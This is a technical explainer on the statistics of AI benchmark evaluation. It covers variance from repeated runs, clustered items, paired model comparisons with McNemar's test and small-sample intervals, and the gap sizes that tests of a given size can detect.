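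Miller works out a case in which the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The variance between items is then 1/12. The average of pᵢ is 1/2 and the average of pᵢ² is 1/3, so the average within-item variance is 1/6. Compared with a single run, K runs multiply the variance of the score by

(1/12 + 1/(6K)) / (1/4) = (1 + 2/K)/3.

Two runs cut the variance by a third, four runs by half, and six by five ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it falls by less. Two runs reduce it by 18%, and unlimited runs would reduce it by 42%. Doubling the number of items would require as many answers as a second run, but would reduce the standard error by 29%.

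If a model answers multiple-choice questions without writing out its reasoning first, the analyst can remove the within-item variance without repeated runs by scoring each item by the probability the model assigns to the correct option. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, also seems to remove this variance, because at a temperature of zero the model always picks the most likely next word.

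Miller advises against changing the temperature for this purpose. In the evenly spread case with true-or-false questions, the model would always solve the items it had solved more than half the time, and never solve the rest. The variance between items would rise from 1/12 to 1/4, equal to the total variance of a single run before the change. The average score can also shift. It would rise from 67% to 75% if the success probabilities were spread evenly between 1/3 and 1.

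### Five runs on 99 coding problems

The split of variance between the two terms depends on the model and the benchmark. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this split in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, using 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. Sixteen models attempted each problem five times with each of two prompts, mostly at a fairly low temperature of 0.3. LeetCode's judge checked whether each program was correct.

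On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so repeating them added little information. Unlimited repetition could divide the variance of a single-run score by at most

1 + (within-item variance / variance between items).

This ratio was 1.34 for the median model, so unlimited runs would narrow its confidence interval by 1 − 1/√1.34, or 14%. Even for Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest ratio, the interval would narrow by at most 23%.

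Putting all 495 answers per model from five runs of 99 problems into the Wilson formula gives an interval of the wrong width for both targets. GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its attempts with the more detailed prompt, and its pooled interval is 8.6 points wide. The interval should be 18.2 points wide for new problems and 4.1 points wide for these 99 problems. For the median model, too, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

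Zhou and colleagues also simulated data resembling the results of three of the models to see how often 95% intervals contained the right value. Pooled intervals contained the accuracy on new problems only 60% to 72% of the time. Intervals made for the fixed set did reasonably well for that set, containing its accuracy 91% to 95% of the time, but they contained the accuracy on new problems only 12% to 48% of the time. Using a fixed-set interval to estimate accuracy on new problems is therefore a worse mistake than pooling.

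Many of the differences on the leaderboard are no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the choice of problems. Zhou and colleagues compared each model with the one ranked just below it and could not distinguish the two models at the 95% level in 12 of the 15 pairs, including first and second place and second and third.

The correct calculation for new problems is simple. The analyst first averages the runs on each item, so a problem that the model solves on four of five attempts scores 0.8. Dividing the standard deviation of the 99 item scores by √99 gives the standard error. For the fixed set, the analyst estimates the within-item variance of each item as

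K/(K − 1) × p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ),

where p̂ᵢ is the share of the K runs in which the model solved item i. The average of these values, divided by the total number of answers, is the squared standard error. For GPT-4.1 it is 0.0545/495, so the standard error is 1.05 points. This calculation requires at least two runs, because a single run cannot show how much the outcome varies.

Repetition can still be worthwhile if new items are expensive. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per item that gives the most precise estimate for new problems on a fixed budget:

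√((within-item variance × cost of an item) / (variance between items × cost of a run)).

On their benchmark, running each problem more than once becomes worthwhile when writing and checking a new problem takes more than about 3.5 times the resources of a single run. Five runs per problem are optimal when it takes about 88 times the resources.

### Benchmarks with less stable results

Repeating runs can help more on other benchmarks than it did on the LeetCode problems, where the benefit was small. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested AI agents, which use tools and work through a task in many steps. The agents attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, ten times in each of 12 configurations. Within a configuration, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved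 34.4% of the tasks on an average run. It would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so its results would be mixed on about 37% of the tasks, compared with about 20% of the LeetCode problems.

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that use a scientific simulator. GPT-5.1 answered its 200 items four times and got an even higher share of them, 59%, right in some runs and wrong in others.

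Some of these differences probably come from the temperature. Wang measured both kinds of variance on CRUXEval, a test of understanding computer programs. At a temperature of 0.2, most of the variance came from the choice of items, and at 0.8 most came from the model's answers, while the total stayed about the same. Zhou and colleagues warn that their 14% applies only to the temperature they used. Even at a temperature of zero, results are not fully repeatable, because small numerical differences in how the hardware processes requests can change an answer. In one zero-temperature configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

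Wang also found that when two models answer the same items, averaging several runs can make the comparison between them far more precise, even when it barely improves the precision of a single model's accuracy estimate. Part of the variance between items cancels out of the difference between the two scores. The item variance that remained was usually smaller than the variance from the models' answers, which averaging reduces.

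Some reports repeat a benchmark a few times and give the standard deviation of the scores. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centred models, reports this for three runs per benchmark. Almost 90% of results varied by less than 1 point, and on a cultural benchmark with 180 questions, the standard deviation averaged 1.3 points. These figures correctly describe how much scores change when the same questions are run again. If the 180 questions are treated as a sample of similar questions, the standard error of a single run scoring 70% would be 3.4 points. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, a benchmark with fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for basing its confidence intervals only on differences between runs.

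Three or five total scores also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation between runs. Calculating the variance for each item and averaging over the items, as in the formula for the fixed set, gives a much better one. In Wang's example with 100 items and five runs, this method makes the variance of the estimate about 500 times smaller.

The method assumes that chance acts on each item separately. If a slow server makes an agent run out of time on many tasks in the same run, scores will vary more between runs than the formula predicts. The *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* results may be an example. With 200 independent items, the standard deviation between runs should be at most 3.5 points, but the reported value is 4.1. This could also be chance, since there were only a few runs. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found signs of such extra variation on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition,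 and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. Allowing for it hardly changed the ranking of the agents, but standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty.

### Related items

Even with one run per item, the Wilson interval is too narrow if the items come in clusters, such as ten questions about one reading passage. A model that misreads the passage may get most of the questions wrong, so the ten results contain less information than results from ten questions on separate passages.

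A clustered standard error allows for this. Let s be the score on an item and s̄ the average score on the whole test. The formula is

√(sum over clusters of (sum of s − s̄ within the cluster)²) / n.

If the items within a cluster are unrelated, positive and negative deviations tend to cancel before the analyst squares the sum, so the result is close to the ordinary standard error. The deviations add up and the squared sum is large if the model tends to get a cluster's items all right or all wrong. Miller recommends this method whenever benchmark authors chose the items in groups.

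For clusters of equal size, there is a shortcut that survey statisticians have used for decades. Suppose each cluster has m items, each score has variance v, and any two scores in the same cluster have correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho). The sum of the m scores has variance

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. It multiplies the variance, so its square root multiplies the standard error. Dividing the item count by the design effect gives the effective item count, which is the number of independent items that would give the same standard error.

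Suppose the 30 algebra items on the invented test are ten problems, each in three versions with different numbers. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, and the effective item count is 15. Model A's standard error rises from 7.3 to 10.3 points. Putting 12 out of 15 into the Wilson formula gives an approximate interval of 55% to 93%, compared with 63% to 91% for independent items.

Repeated runs on the same item also form a cluster. In the LeetCode data, the median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.744, so the design effect for five runs is 1 + 4 × 0.744, or about 4. The 495 answers therefore carry about as much information as 124 independent ones, only a quarter more than the 99 answers from a single run.

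Miller calculated clustered standard errors from real results of Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same mathematics questions in ten languages. The last column follows from the measured ratios:

| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Effective item count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
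| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but a much smaller effective item count. DROP has about 16 questions per passage, compared with about 3 for RACE-H, and its results within a passage are more strongly correlated. The design effects imply a correlation of roughly 0.5 for DROP and 0.1 for RACE-H.

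### Ten templates or a hundred

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well the design effect predicts the spread of real scores. One of the benchmarks was GSM-Symbolic, which turns grade-school mathematics questions into templates and fills each with different details to produce many problems. A small mathematics model answered every problem 64 times, and Qiu then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems from the results. All the tests had the same mix of difficulty levels, but the number of templates varied:

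| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every case, because the formula uses only the number of problems. With ten templates, they failed to contain the model's accuracy on the whole pool about half the time. The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74, so the design effect was 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, and the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones.

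The formula predicts that the standard deviation will grow by a factor of √7.7, or 2.8, but it grew by a factor of 3.5. Qiu attributes the gap to the tests with 100 templates, which used much of the available pool. Different draws therefore overlapped, and their scores varied less than they would have with an unlimited supply of templates. When Qiu allowed for this, the predictions matched the results on other questions to within a few percent for a typical split of the data. The design effect also works well for its usual purpose of correcting an ordinary standard error. With ten templates, the corrected standard error was 9.4 points, close to the true 9.2.

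Qiu analysed the public results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects (repositories). The median correlation between tasks from the same repository was only 0.034. Scores on 40-task tests had a standard deviation of 7.1 points when Qiu drew the tasks at random and 9.0 points when they all came from two repositories. The 40 tasks from two repositories still gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. Much of this small effect arose because some repositories have harder tasks than others. How serious a problem related items are therefore depends on how they are related, not just on whether they share a source.

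Clustered standard errors are reliable only with a reasonable number of clusters. Qiu tested the equivalent bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters. On GSM-Symbolic, its 95% intervals had 93% coverage with 20 templates and 85% with ten. On SWE-bench, coverage was 53% with two repositories and 0% with one, because a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ. Qiu instead estimates the correlation from earlier results and multiplies the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated tests, including those with one repository.

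### A robot benchmark with ten tasks

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, presents a benchmark in which language models control a simulated robot. Each model attempts ten household and industrial tasks, each in ten episodes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. If the episodes were independent items, the Wilson interval would be 51% to 70%.

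The successes were spread very unevenly across the tasks. Astra succeeded in all ten episodes each of playing a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, fitting parts on a conveyor and walking to a goal, for a total of 40 successes. It failed in all ten episodes of putting laundry into the washing machine. The other 21 successes came from 50 episodes of chess, carrying a box to a shelf, loading a dishwasher, pouring water through a coffee dripper and watering plants. Few of them can have come from the dishwasher task, since all the models together got only five dishes into the rack in 90 episodes.

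For new episodes of these same ten tasks, the Wilson interval is probably too wide. The five tasks with perfect or zero scores add nothing to the estimated variance within tasks. The other five add the most if Astra succeeds equally often on each of them, about 42% of the time. The standard error is then √(50 × 0.42 × 0.58)/100, or 3.5 points, compared with 4.9 for 100 independent items. This figure is rough, because ten successes out of ten don't prove that Astra always succeeds at a task, and the Wilson interval for that score starts at 72%.

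The Wilson interval is far too narrow when applied to other tasks of this kind. The test has ten clusters, and the standard error depends on how much their success rates differ. It is between 11 and 16 points, depending on how the 21 successes divide among the five tasks, so the 100 episodes give less precision than 20 independent ones would. With only ten clusters, the standard error is itself uncertain, so statisticians replace the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 2.26 from the t-distribution. Even with the smallest possible standard error, the interval runs from about 35% to 87%.

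Neither calculation allows for differences in what the model learned beforehand. Before the ten scored episodes of a task, each model practises for five episodes and may keep the notes and code it writes. All ten scored episodes start from copies of the same files. If Astra discovered a good way to hold the kettle during practice, all ten attempts at watering plants could benefit, and a mistake in the notes could spoil all ten. A second practice session might lead to quite different results, but the scored episodes can't show how different, for the same reason that one repository can't show how repositories differ. To measure this variation, Artificial Analysis would have to repeat the practice several times for each task.

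### Are benchmark items a sample of anything?

Artificial Analysis chose its ten tasks to cover four groups of skills. Like the items in most benchmarks, they are not the random sample that the formulas assume, so there is reason to doubt any interval for "similar items". Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own study. They used the most recent free LeetCode problems, so the nearest real population is all free problems released in that period, and they had practically all of them. They call the wider interpretation an idealization and also report intervals for the fixed set.

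Intervals for only the fixed items don't need an imaginary population, although they still assume that the runs are independent and that the conditions stay the same. If models A and B each gave the same answers on every run, their scores of 24 and 18 on these 30 algebra items would have no uncertainty. But most readers want to know how the models would do on other items, such as algebra homework. For that question, leaving out the variance between items would treat the choice of items as if it made no difference, which is a stronger assumption than random sampling.

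A random-sampling interval can be too wide as well as too narrow. Benchmark authors often balance their items across topics and difficulty levels, and a second test balanced the same way would resemble the first more closely than a random draw would. In Qiu's experiments with MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, ordinary 95% intervals contained the score on the whole pool only 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed between draws, and 99% of the time when the mix stayed fixed. The limited size of the pool may have contributed to the 99% figure.

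Other errors don't show up in the variance. The algebra items may be easier than the problems in a student's homework, or may have appeared in a model's training data. More items from the same source would narrow the interval without correcting either error.

The interval for similar items shows only how much the score could have differed with other items drawn from the same source in the same way. For model A in algebra, it runs from 63% to 91% if the 30 items are independent, and from about 55% to 93% if they are ten problems in three versions each. Someone who applies the result to homework from a different source also has to judge how similar the problems are, and should usually expect more uncertainty than the interval shows.

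## Comparing two models on the same items

On the invented test of 500 items, model A has an observed accuracy of 73% and model B has 67%. The gap is statistically significant even though the models' Wilson intervals overlap (68.9% to 76.7% for A and 62.8% to 71.0% for B). A statistical test designed for comparing two models on the same items gives a p-value of about 0.004, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models had the same true accuracy.

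### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong test

Suppose two models take separate tests and each score has a standard error of s. Each 95% interval extends 1.96s to either side, so the intervals separate only when the gap between the scores is more than 3.92s. The gap between independent scores has a standard error of √2 × s, so it is significant at the 0.05 level when it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s. Any gap between 2.77s and 3.92s is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap. Requiring the intervals to separate is equivalent to using a p-value threshold of about 0.006 instead of 0.05.

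The overlap check is too strict because it adds the two margins of error, as if both scores were far off in opposite directions. That happens much less often than one score being far off. On the invented test, the simple intervals would stop overlapping only if A led by more than 8.0 points. A lead of 5.7 points would be significant if the models had taken separate tests, and about 4 points is enough when they take the same one. Arawjo says people commonly judge whether the best-scoring model is really best by looking at whether error bars overlap, but that this "does not answer the question".

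If the two models' simple confidence intervals don't overlap, the gap between them is significant, because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors. The gap can also be significant when the intervals do overlap, so this check can miss significant gaps.

Another shortcut is to check whether one model's score lies outside the other's interval. This can be too lenient, because two equally good models on separate tests would appear to differ about 17% of the time. In algebra, B's 60% is below A's interval of 62.7% to 90.5%, and A's 80% is above B's interval of 42.3% to 75.4%, but A's lead is not significant.

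### The unpaired and paired standard errors

For separate tests, the standard error of the gap is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²),

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. On the invented test this is 2.9 points, so the unpaired interval for A's lead is 6 ± 5.7, or 0.3 to 11.7 points.

This formula doesn't account for both models answering the same items. If a test contains many hard items, both scores fall and the gap between them changes little. If the models took separate tests, one model might get all the hard items. Wang compares this to exams, where a 10-point gap means more if two people took the same exam than if one took this year's and the other took last year's, which may have been easier.

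A paired comparison subtracts B's score from A's on each item and treats the differences as a single set of data. The standard error of their average is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two models' item scores. If both models tend to succeed on the same items, r is positive and the last term makes the standard error smaller. On the invented test r is 0.50, and the standard error falls from 2.9 to 2.0 points. This halves the variance, so pairing helps as much as doubling the number of items.

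Miller treats each item score as the model's success probability on that item plus a random deviation. Subtracting one model's scores from the other's cancels the shared part of the success probabilities but not the deviations, which are unrelated. Pairing therefore reduces the standard error to the extent that the models agree on which items are easy and which are hard. Miller calls this gain "free" and recommends paired standard errors wherever practicable.

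The gain from pairing can be large. *DRBENCHER* (2026) tests agents on questions that require identifying something, looking up its properties and doing a calculation. It reports that Claude Opus 4.6 got 20.1% of 268 questions right and Gemini Flash 18.4%. A paired test gives a p-value of 0.243, while an unpaired test on the same percentages would give about 0.62. The gap isn't significant in either test, but the paired test uses much more of the information in the data.

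Pairing helps less when models fail on different items. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) compared AI models on specialist examination questions in Spanish and English. In Spanish, one model, Clef, made 14 errors, and another, Jev, made only four of those errors. In algebra on the invented test, r is 0.10, so pairing lowers the standard error of the gap only from 11.5 to 11.0 points.

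### An interval from the discordant items

With right-or-wrong scores, the paired calculation needs only three numbers. Let b be the number of items that only A gets right, c the number that only B gets right, and n the total number of items. A's score minus B's is 1 on the b items, −1 on the c items, and 0 on the rest, where both models are right or both are wrong.

The average difference is therefore (b − c)/n. The squared difference is 1 on each discordant item and 0 elsewhere, so its average is (b + c)/n. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

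(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)².

Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the standard error, and the 95% interval for the gap is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

On the whole test, b is 68 and c is 38. The standard error is √(106 − 1.8)/500, or 2.04 points, and the interval runs from 2.0 to 10.0 points. In algebra, b is 9 and c is 3. The standard error is √(12 − 1.2)/30, or 11.0 points, and the interval runs from about −1 to 41 points.

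So the test establishes A's 6-point lead overall but not its 20-point lead in algebra. The best estimate of the algebra lead is still 20 points, and a true lead of 40 points would fit the data about as well as no lead at all, so the result doesn't show that the models are equally good at algebra.

The two accuracies alone don't determine the interval. Here are four ways in which A could get 365 of 500 items right and B 335:

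| Only A right | Only B right | Correlation | Standard error | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0.87 | 1.1 points | 3.9 to 8.1 |
| 68 | 38 | 0.50 | 2.0 points | 2.0 to 10.0 |
| 120 | 90 | 0.00 | 2.9 points | 0.3 to 11.7 |
| 165 | 135 | −0.43 | 3.5 points | −0.8 to 12.8 |

In the first row, A solves every item that B solves, plus 30 more. In the last row, the two models never fail the same item, and the same 6-point lead is no longer significant.

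### McNemar's test

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a significance test for this kind of data in 1947. If the models have the same true accuracy, a discordant item, which only one model answers correctly, is equally likely to favour either model. The test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one under that assumption.

In algebra, the split is 9 to 3. Of the 4,096 equally likely sequences of 12 coin tosses, 220 have nine heads, 66 have ten, 12 have eleven and one has twelve. The chance of nine or more heads is therefore 299/4,096, or 7.3%. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided split in B's favour gives a p-value of 0.15. This calculation is the exact version of the test. For the whole benchmark, where the split is 68 to 38, it gives a p-value of about 0.005.

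Items that both models get right or both get wrong do not affect the p-value. If one model alone is right on 9 items and the other alone is right on 3, the p-value is 0.15 whether the test has 30 items or 3,000, although the accuracy gap is 20 points in the first case and 0.2 points in the second. The strength of a comparison therefore depends more on the number of these discordant items than on the total number of items.

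With few discordant items, the result can depend on a single item. If only A, rather than only B, had solved one of the three algebra items that went to B, the split would be 10 to 2 and the p-value 0.04. With five or fewer discordant items, the exact test cannot give a significant result, because even a split of 5 to 0 has a p-value of 0.06.

*Structured Clinical Memory as Context for Probabilistic Decision Models* (2026) tested an AI model on 120 medical questions with and without a structured clinical memory added to the case description. The memory raised the number of right answers from 108 to 112. Only six questions were discordant, meaning the model got them right in one condition and wrong in the other. With the memory, five of these must have changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong, which gives an exact p-value of 0.22. Only a 6 to 0 split would have been significant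 at the 0.05 level.

The exact test is cautious for the same reason as the Clopper–Pearson interval. With 12 discordant items, 10 to 2 is the least lopsided split that counts as significant, and equally good models produce a split at least that lopsided only 3.9% of the time, not 5%. Like the mid-P interval, the mid-p version gives the observed result only half weight. For algebra, this subtracts 220/4,096 from the exact p-value and leaves 0.09. A third version uses the normal approximation and compares

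(b − c)/√(b + c)

with 1.96. In algebra this is 6/√12, or 1.73, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.08. None of the versions makes A's algebra lead significant.

The choice of version can still matter with well over 100 pairs if most of them are concordant. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes 161 cancer patients whose response to treatment was measured before and after an additional course of drugs. The response was complete only after the additional course in 16 patients and only before it in 6. The exact p-value is 0.053 and the mid-p value is 0.035.

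Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often each version would find a difference between two equal proportions. They covered 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, adding up the probabilities of all possible results instead of simulating them. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm in at most 5% of cases:

| Version | Average false-alarm rate | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
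| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% |
| Normal approximation | 4.3% | 5.4% |

The averages are low partly because many scenarios had proportions near 0% or 100%, where discordant pairs are rare. The exact version is more conservative, so it misses more real differences. It needed 49 pairs on average to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 25 points, compared with 43 for the mid-p version.

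Fagerland and colleagues conclude that nobody should ever use the exact version. They also reject the normal approximation with a "continuity correction", an adjustment that makes it behave like the exact version. The *evalci* software nevertheless uses both, the exact version when there are fewer than 25 discordant items and the continuity correction otherwise. The studies of clinical memory and rheumatology also used the exact version.

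The exact version's one advantage is that it guarantees a false-alarm rate below 5% if the items are independent. The mid-p version doesn't guarantee this, but its rate never exceeded 5% in the scenarios, so it is the better default. Analysts should choose the version before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick whichever one makes a gap significant. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) followed this practice by documenting its statistical methods before collecting answers to 1,273 questions.

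### Small-sample intervals for the gap

The simple paired interval has the same weakness as the Wald interval for one accuracy. It shrinks to zero width if two models agree on every item.

Bonett and Price proposed a remedy in 2012 that resembles the Agresti–Coull rule. The analyst adds two imaginary items, one that only A gets right and one that only B gets right, and then uses the simple formula. In algebra, the split becomes 10 to 4 on 32 items, which lowers the estimated gap to 18.8 points, with an interval from −3.2 to 40.7. If two models agree on all 30 items, the interval runs from −8.7 to 8.7 points. The experiment with clinical memory reported no interval for the difference, but the Bonett–Price interval is −1.2 to 7.8 points.

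Newcombe's interval combines the Wilson intervals of the two models. To find the lower limit for A's lead, the analyst takes the distance x from A's score down to its Wilson lower limit and the distance y from B's score up to its Wilson upper limit. The lower limit is the observed gap minus

√(x² + y² − 2rxy).

This is the paired standard error formula with the Wilson distances in place of the standard errors. The upper limit uses the other two distances. A common version, method 10, first reduces a positive r slightly to be cautious. For algebra, it gives an interval of −3.0 to 40.4 points. The study with 1,273 medical questions reported these intervals to supplement bootstrap intervals.

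Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian method. It assumes that each model has a hidden score on each item and answers correctly if that score is above zero. The two models' scores follow a joint normal distribution with some correlation. The prior is flat for both accuracies and favours positive correlations. The method draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from the prior, and weights each combination by how likely it makes the four observed counts: both right, only A right, only B right and neither right. It then resamples the combinations according to these weights, and the middle 95% of the resulting accuracy gaps form the interval. The resampled combinations also give the probability that A is better than B.

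All of these methods agree with the simple formula about the invented test:

| Method | Algebra | Whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | −2.6 to 42.6 | 0.3 to 11.7 |
| Simple paired | −1.5 to 41.5 | 2.0 to 10.0 |
| Newcombe, method 10 | −3.0 to 40.4 | 2.0 to 10.0 |
| Bonett–Price | −3.2 to 40.7 | 2.0 to 10.0 |

With 500 items, the paired methods are indistinguishable.

### Simulations of paired comparisons

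Bowyer and colleagues tested their paired method on simulated pairs of models that answered 3, 10, 30 or 100 items. On small tests, intervals from the normal approximation and the bootstrap contained the true gap much less often than they should, while the Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage. The Bayesian intervals also tended to be narrower for a given coverage.

As in the single-score experiment, the simulated data matched the Bayesian method's assumptions, which gave it an advantage. Bowyer and colleagues also varied the distribution of true accuracies, and the Bayesian intervals still did at least as well as the paired normal approximation, but these simulations kept the hidden-score model. The main experiment also drew the two accuracies independently, so the models differed by 33 points on average, much more than most models that people want to compare. When both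 models had the same accuracy, the two methods had very similar coverage, and the Bayesian method's advantage appeared as the gap in accuracy grew.

Arawjo compared more methods under harder conditions. The simulated tests had 15 to 100 items, and some scenarios were deliberately lopsided, with nearly all discordant items favouring the same model. These are the results for right-or-wrong items:

| Method | Average coverage | Coverage in the worst scenario | Average width |
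|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 18.6 points |
| May–Johnson, adjusted | 96.2% | 80.0% | 21.4 points |
| Bayesian paired model | 97.4% | 89.0% | 26.7 points |
| Newcombe | 97.8% | 91.0% | 27.4 points |
| Bonett–Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 26.1 points |

The bootstrap fails when discordant items are very rare, because most simulated tests then contain none. Every resample of such a test shows a gap of zero, so the interval misses any true gap, however small. The adjusted May–Johnson interval, another formula for paired data, was the narrowest of the intervals with good average coverage. Arawjo rejected it because of its worst-case coverage and chose Bonett–Price as the default for evalstats.

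The evidence that Bonett–Price beats the Bayesian method is modest. Arawjo simulated 300 tests per scenario, so a coverage figure near 90% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the lowest of many such figures will usually understate the true coverage. Bonett–Price was also more conservative. It detected real differences 20% of the time, compared with 24% for the Bayesian method, and its coverage on 15-item tests was 99%, well above the intended 95%.

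Bonett–Price is also preferable because it needs only a pocket calculator and always gives the same answer for the same counts, while the Bayesian method relies on random draws. Arawjo also found that the Bayesian method gets worse above about 125 items. This is probably because fewer of the 10,000 draws from the prior fit the data as the number of items grows, leaving the interval dependent on a handful of them, which more draws would help fix.

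Arawjo's simulations also support the mid-p version of McNemar's test. On real benchmark results, it raised false alarms 3.2% of the time and detected 33.5% of real differences, compared with 1.7% and 29.0% for the exact version. In the worst scenario, the false-alarm rate was 8.7% for the mid-p version and 6.3% for the exact version. The exact version's true rate can't exceed 5%, so simulation noise accounts for much of the excess.

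### Repeated runs and related items

If each model answers every item several times, the analyst averages the runs on each item and then calculates the paired standard error from these averages. Wang reports that when models score around 50% on the 164 items of HumanEval, the standard error of the gap between them is typically about 6 points unpaired, 4 points paired, and 1 or 2 points when the runs are also averaged.

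In another example, Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two ways of training the same starting model. With one answer per task, the paired gap was 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. Averaging the results of five successive versions of each model, saved during training, raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

McNemar's test needs a single right or wrong result for each item, so it can't use an average such as 0.6. *DRBENCHER* therefore took a majority vote over three runs. This changes what the test compares, because a majority vote gives a model more credit than an average would for an item it solves on 60% of attempts, and less for one it solves on 40%.

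Related items cause the same problem for gaps as for single scores. If the 30 algebra items are ten problems in three versions each, A's nine wins may come from only three problems, and the 12 discordant items are no longer independent coin tosses. To correct for this, Miller applies the clustered standard error to the item differences. The design effect can be smaller for a gap than for either score, because some of what related items share affects both models equally and cancels.

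### When only the two scores are available

Many reports publish only the two accuracies and the item count. Readers can then work out b − c, but not b or c. In algebra, for example, A got six more items right than B, so at least six items must be discordant. At most 18 can be, because the models made only 18 errors in total. The split could be anything from 6–0 (exact p = 0.03) to 12–6 (p = 0.24), so readers can't tell whether the gap is significant without the item results.

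The unpaired interval is the safest option. It is too wide if the models' results are positively correlated, as they usually are, so a gap that is significant in an unpaired test would normally be significant in a paired one too. A's lead on the whole test is significant even in the unpaired test (p = 0.04). For small tests, Bowyer and colleagues suggest an unpaired Bayesian interval, computed by drawing each model's accuracy from its own beta distribution and subtracting. For algebra, this gives an interval of about −3 to 40 points and a probability of about 95% that A is better. This probability depends on the flat priors, and it is one-sided, so it does not contradict an interval that includes zero.

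*evalci* applies the unpaired approach to nine models with accuracies from 69.4% to 89.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions. After a correction for 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o. Shreyas Chandrahas, who wrote the software, points out that a paired analysis would probably find more of the gaps significant, so three is an upper limit.

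Wang offers a less cautious rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the gap is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. The formula gives this result when both scores have the same standard error and r is 0.5. By this rule, each of the three uncertain MMLU gaps is more than three standard errors, so all three would probably be significant even after the correction.

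Wang's rule works well for the invented test as a whole, where the standard errors of A's score and of the gap are both 2.0 points. It fails in algebra, where A's standard error is 7.3 points but the true paired standard error is 11.0 points, because the models' algebra results are almost unrelated. Using 7.3 points would put the lead between about 6 and 34 points and make it look significant. The rule describes typical pairs of models on whole benchmarks, and a category with 30 items can easily deviate from it, so the unpaired interval is the better choice for small categories.

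## How category size limits the gaps that can be detected

Model A's 6-point lead on the whole test is significant and its 20-point lead in algebra is not, mainly because the whole test has 500 items and algebra has only 30. Before running a test, an analyst can calculate how precise a score will be with a given number of items, and the smallest gap between two models that those items could reliably detect.

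### Interval width by item count

Near 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 50/√n percentage points, so a simple 95% interval extends about 98/√n points to either side of the score:

| Items | Value of one item | Margin on either side, normal approximation | Half the width of the Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | 31 points | 26 points |
| 30 | 3.3 points | 18 points | 17 points |
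| 50 | 2 points | 14 points | 13 points |
| 100 | 1 point | 10 points | 10 points |
| 500 | 0.2 points | 4.4 points | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1 points | 3.1 points | 3.1 points |

The normal approximation is only a rough guide with ten items. At 80% accuracy, the normal margin is four fifths of the value in the table, and at 90% it is three fifths.

In a category of 30 items, each item is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a model that scores 76.7% got one more item right than a model that scores 73.3%.

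### Power and the minimum detectable gap

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when the true gap has a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a gap of that size. The minimum detectable gap is the smallest true gap that the test would detect with this probability.

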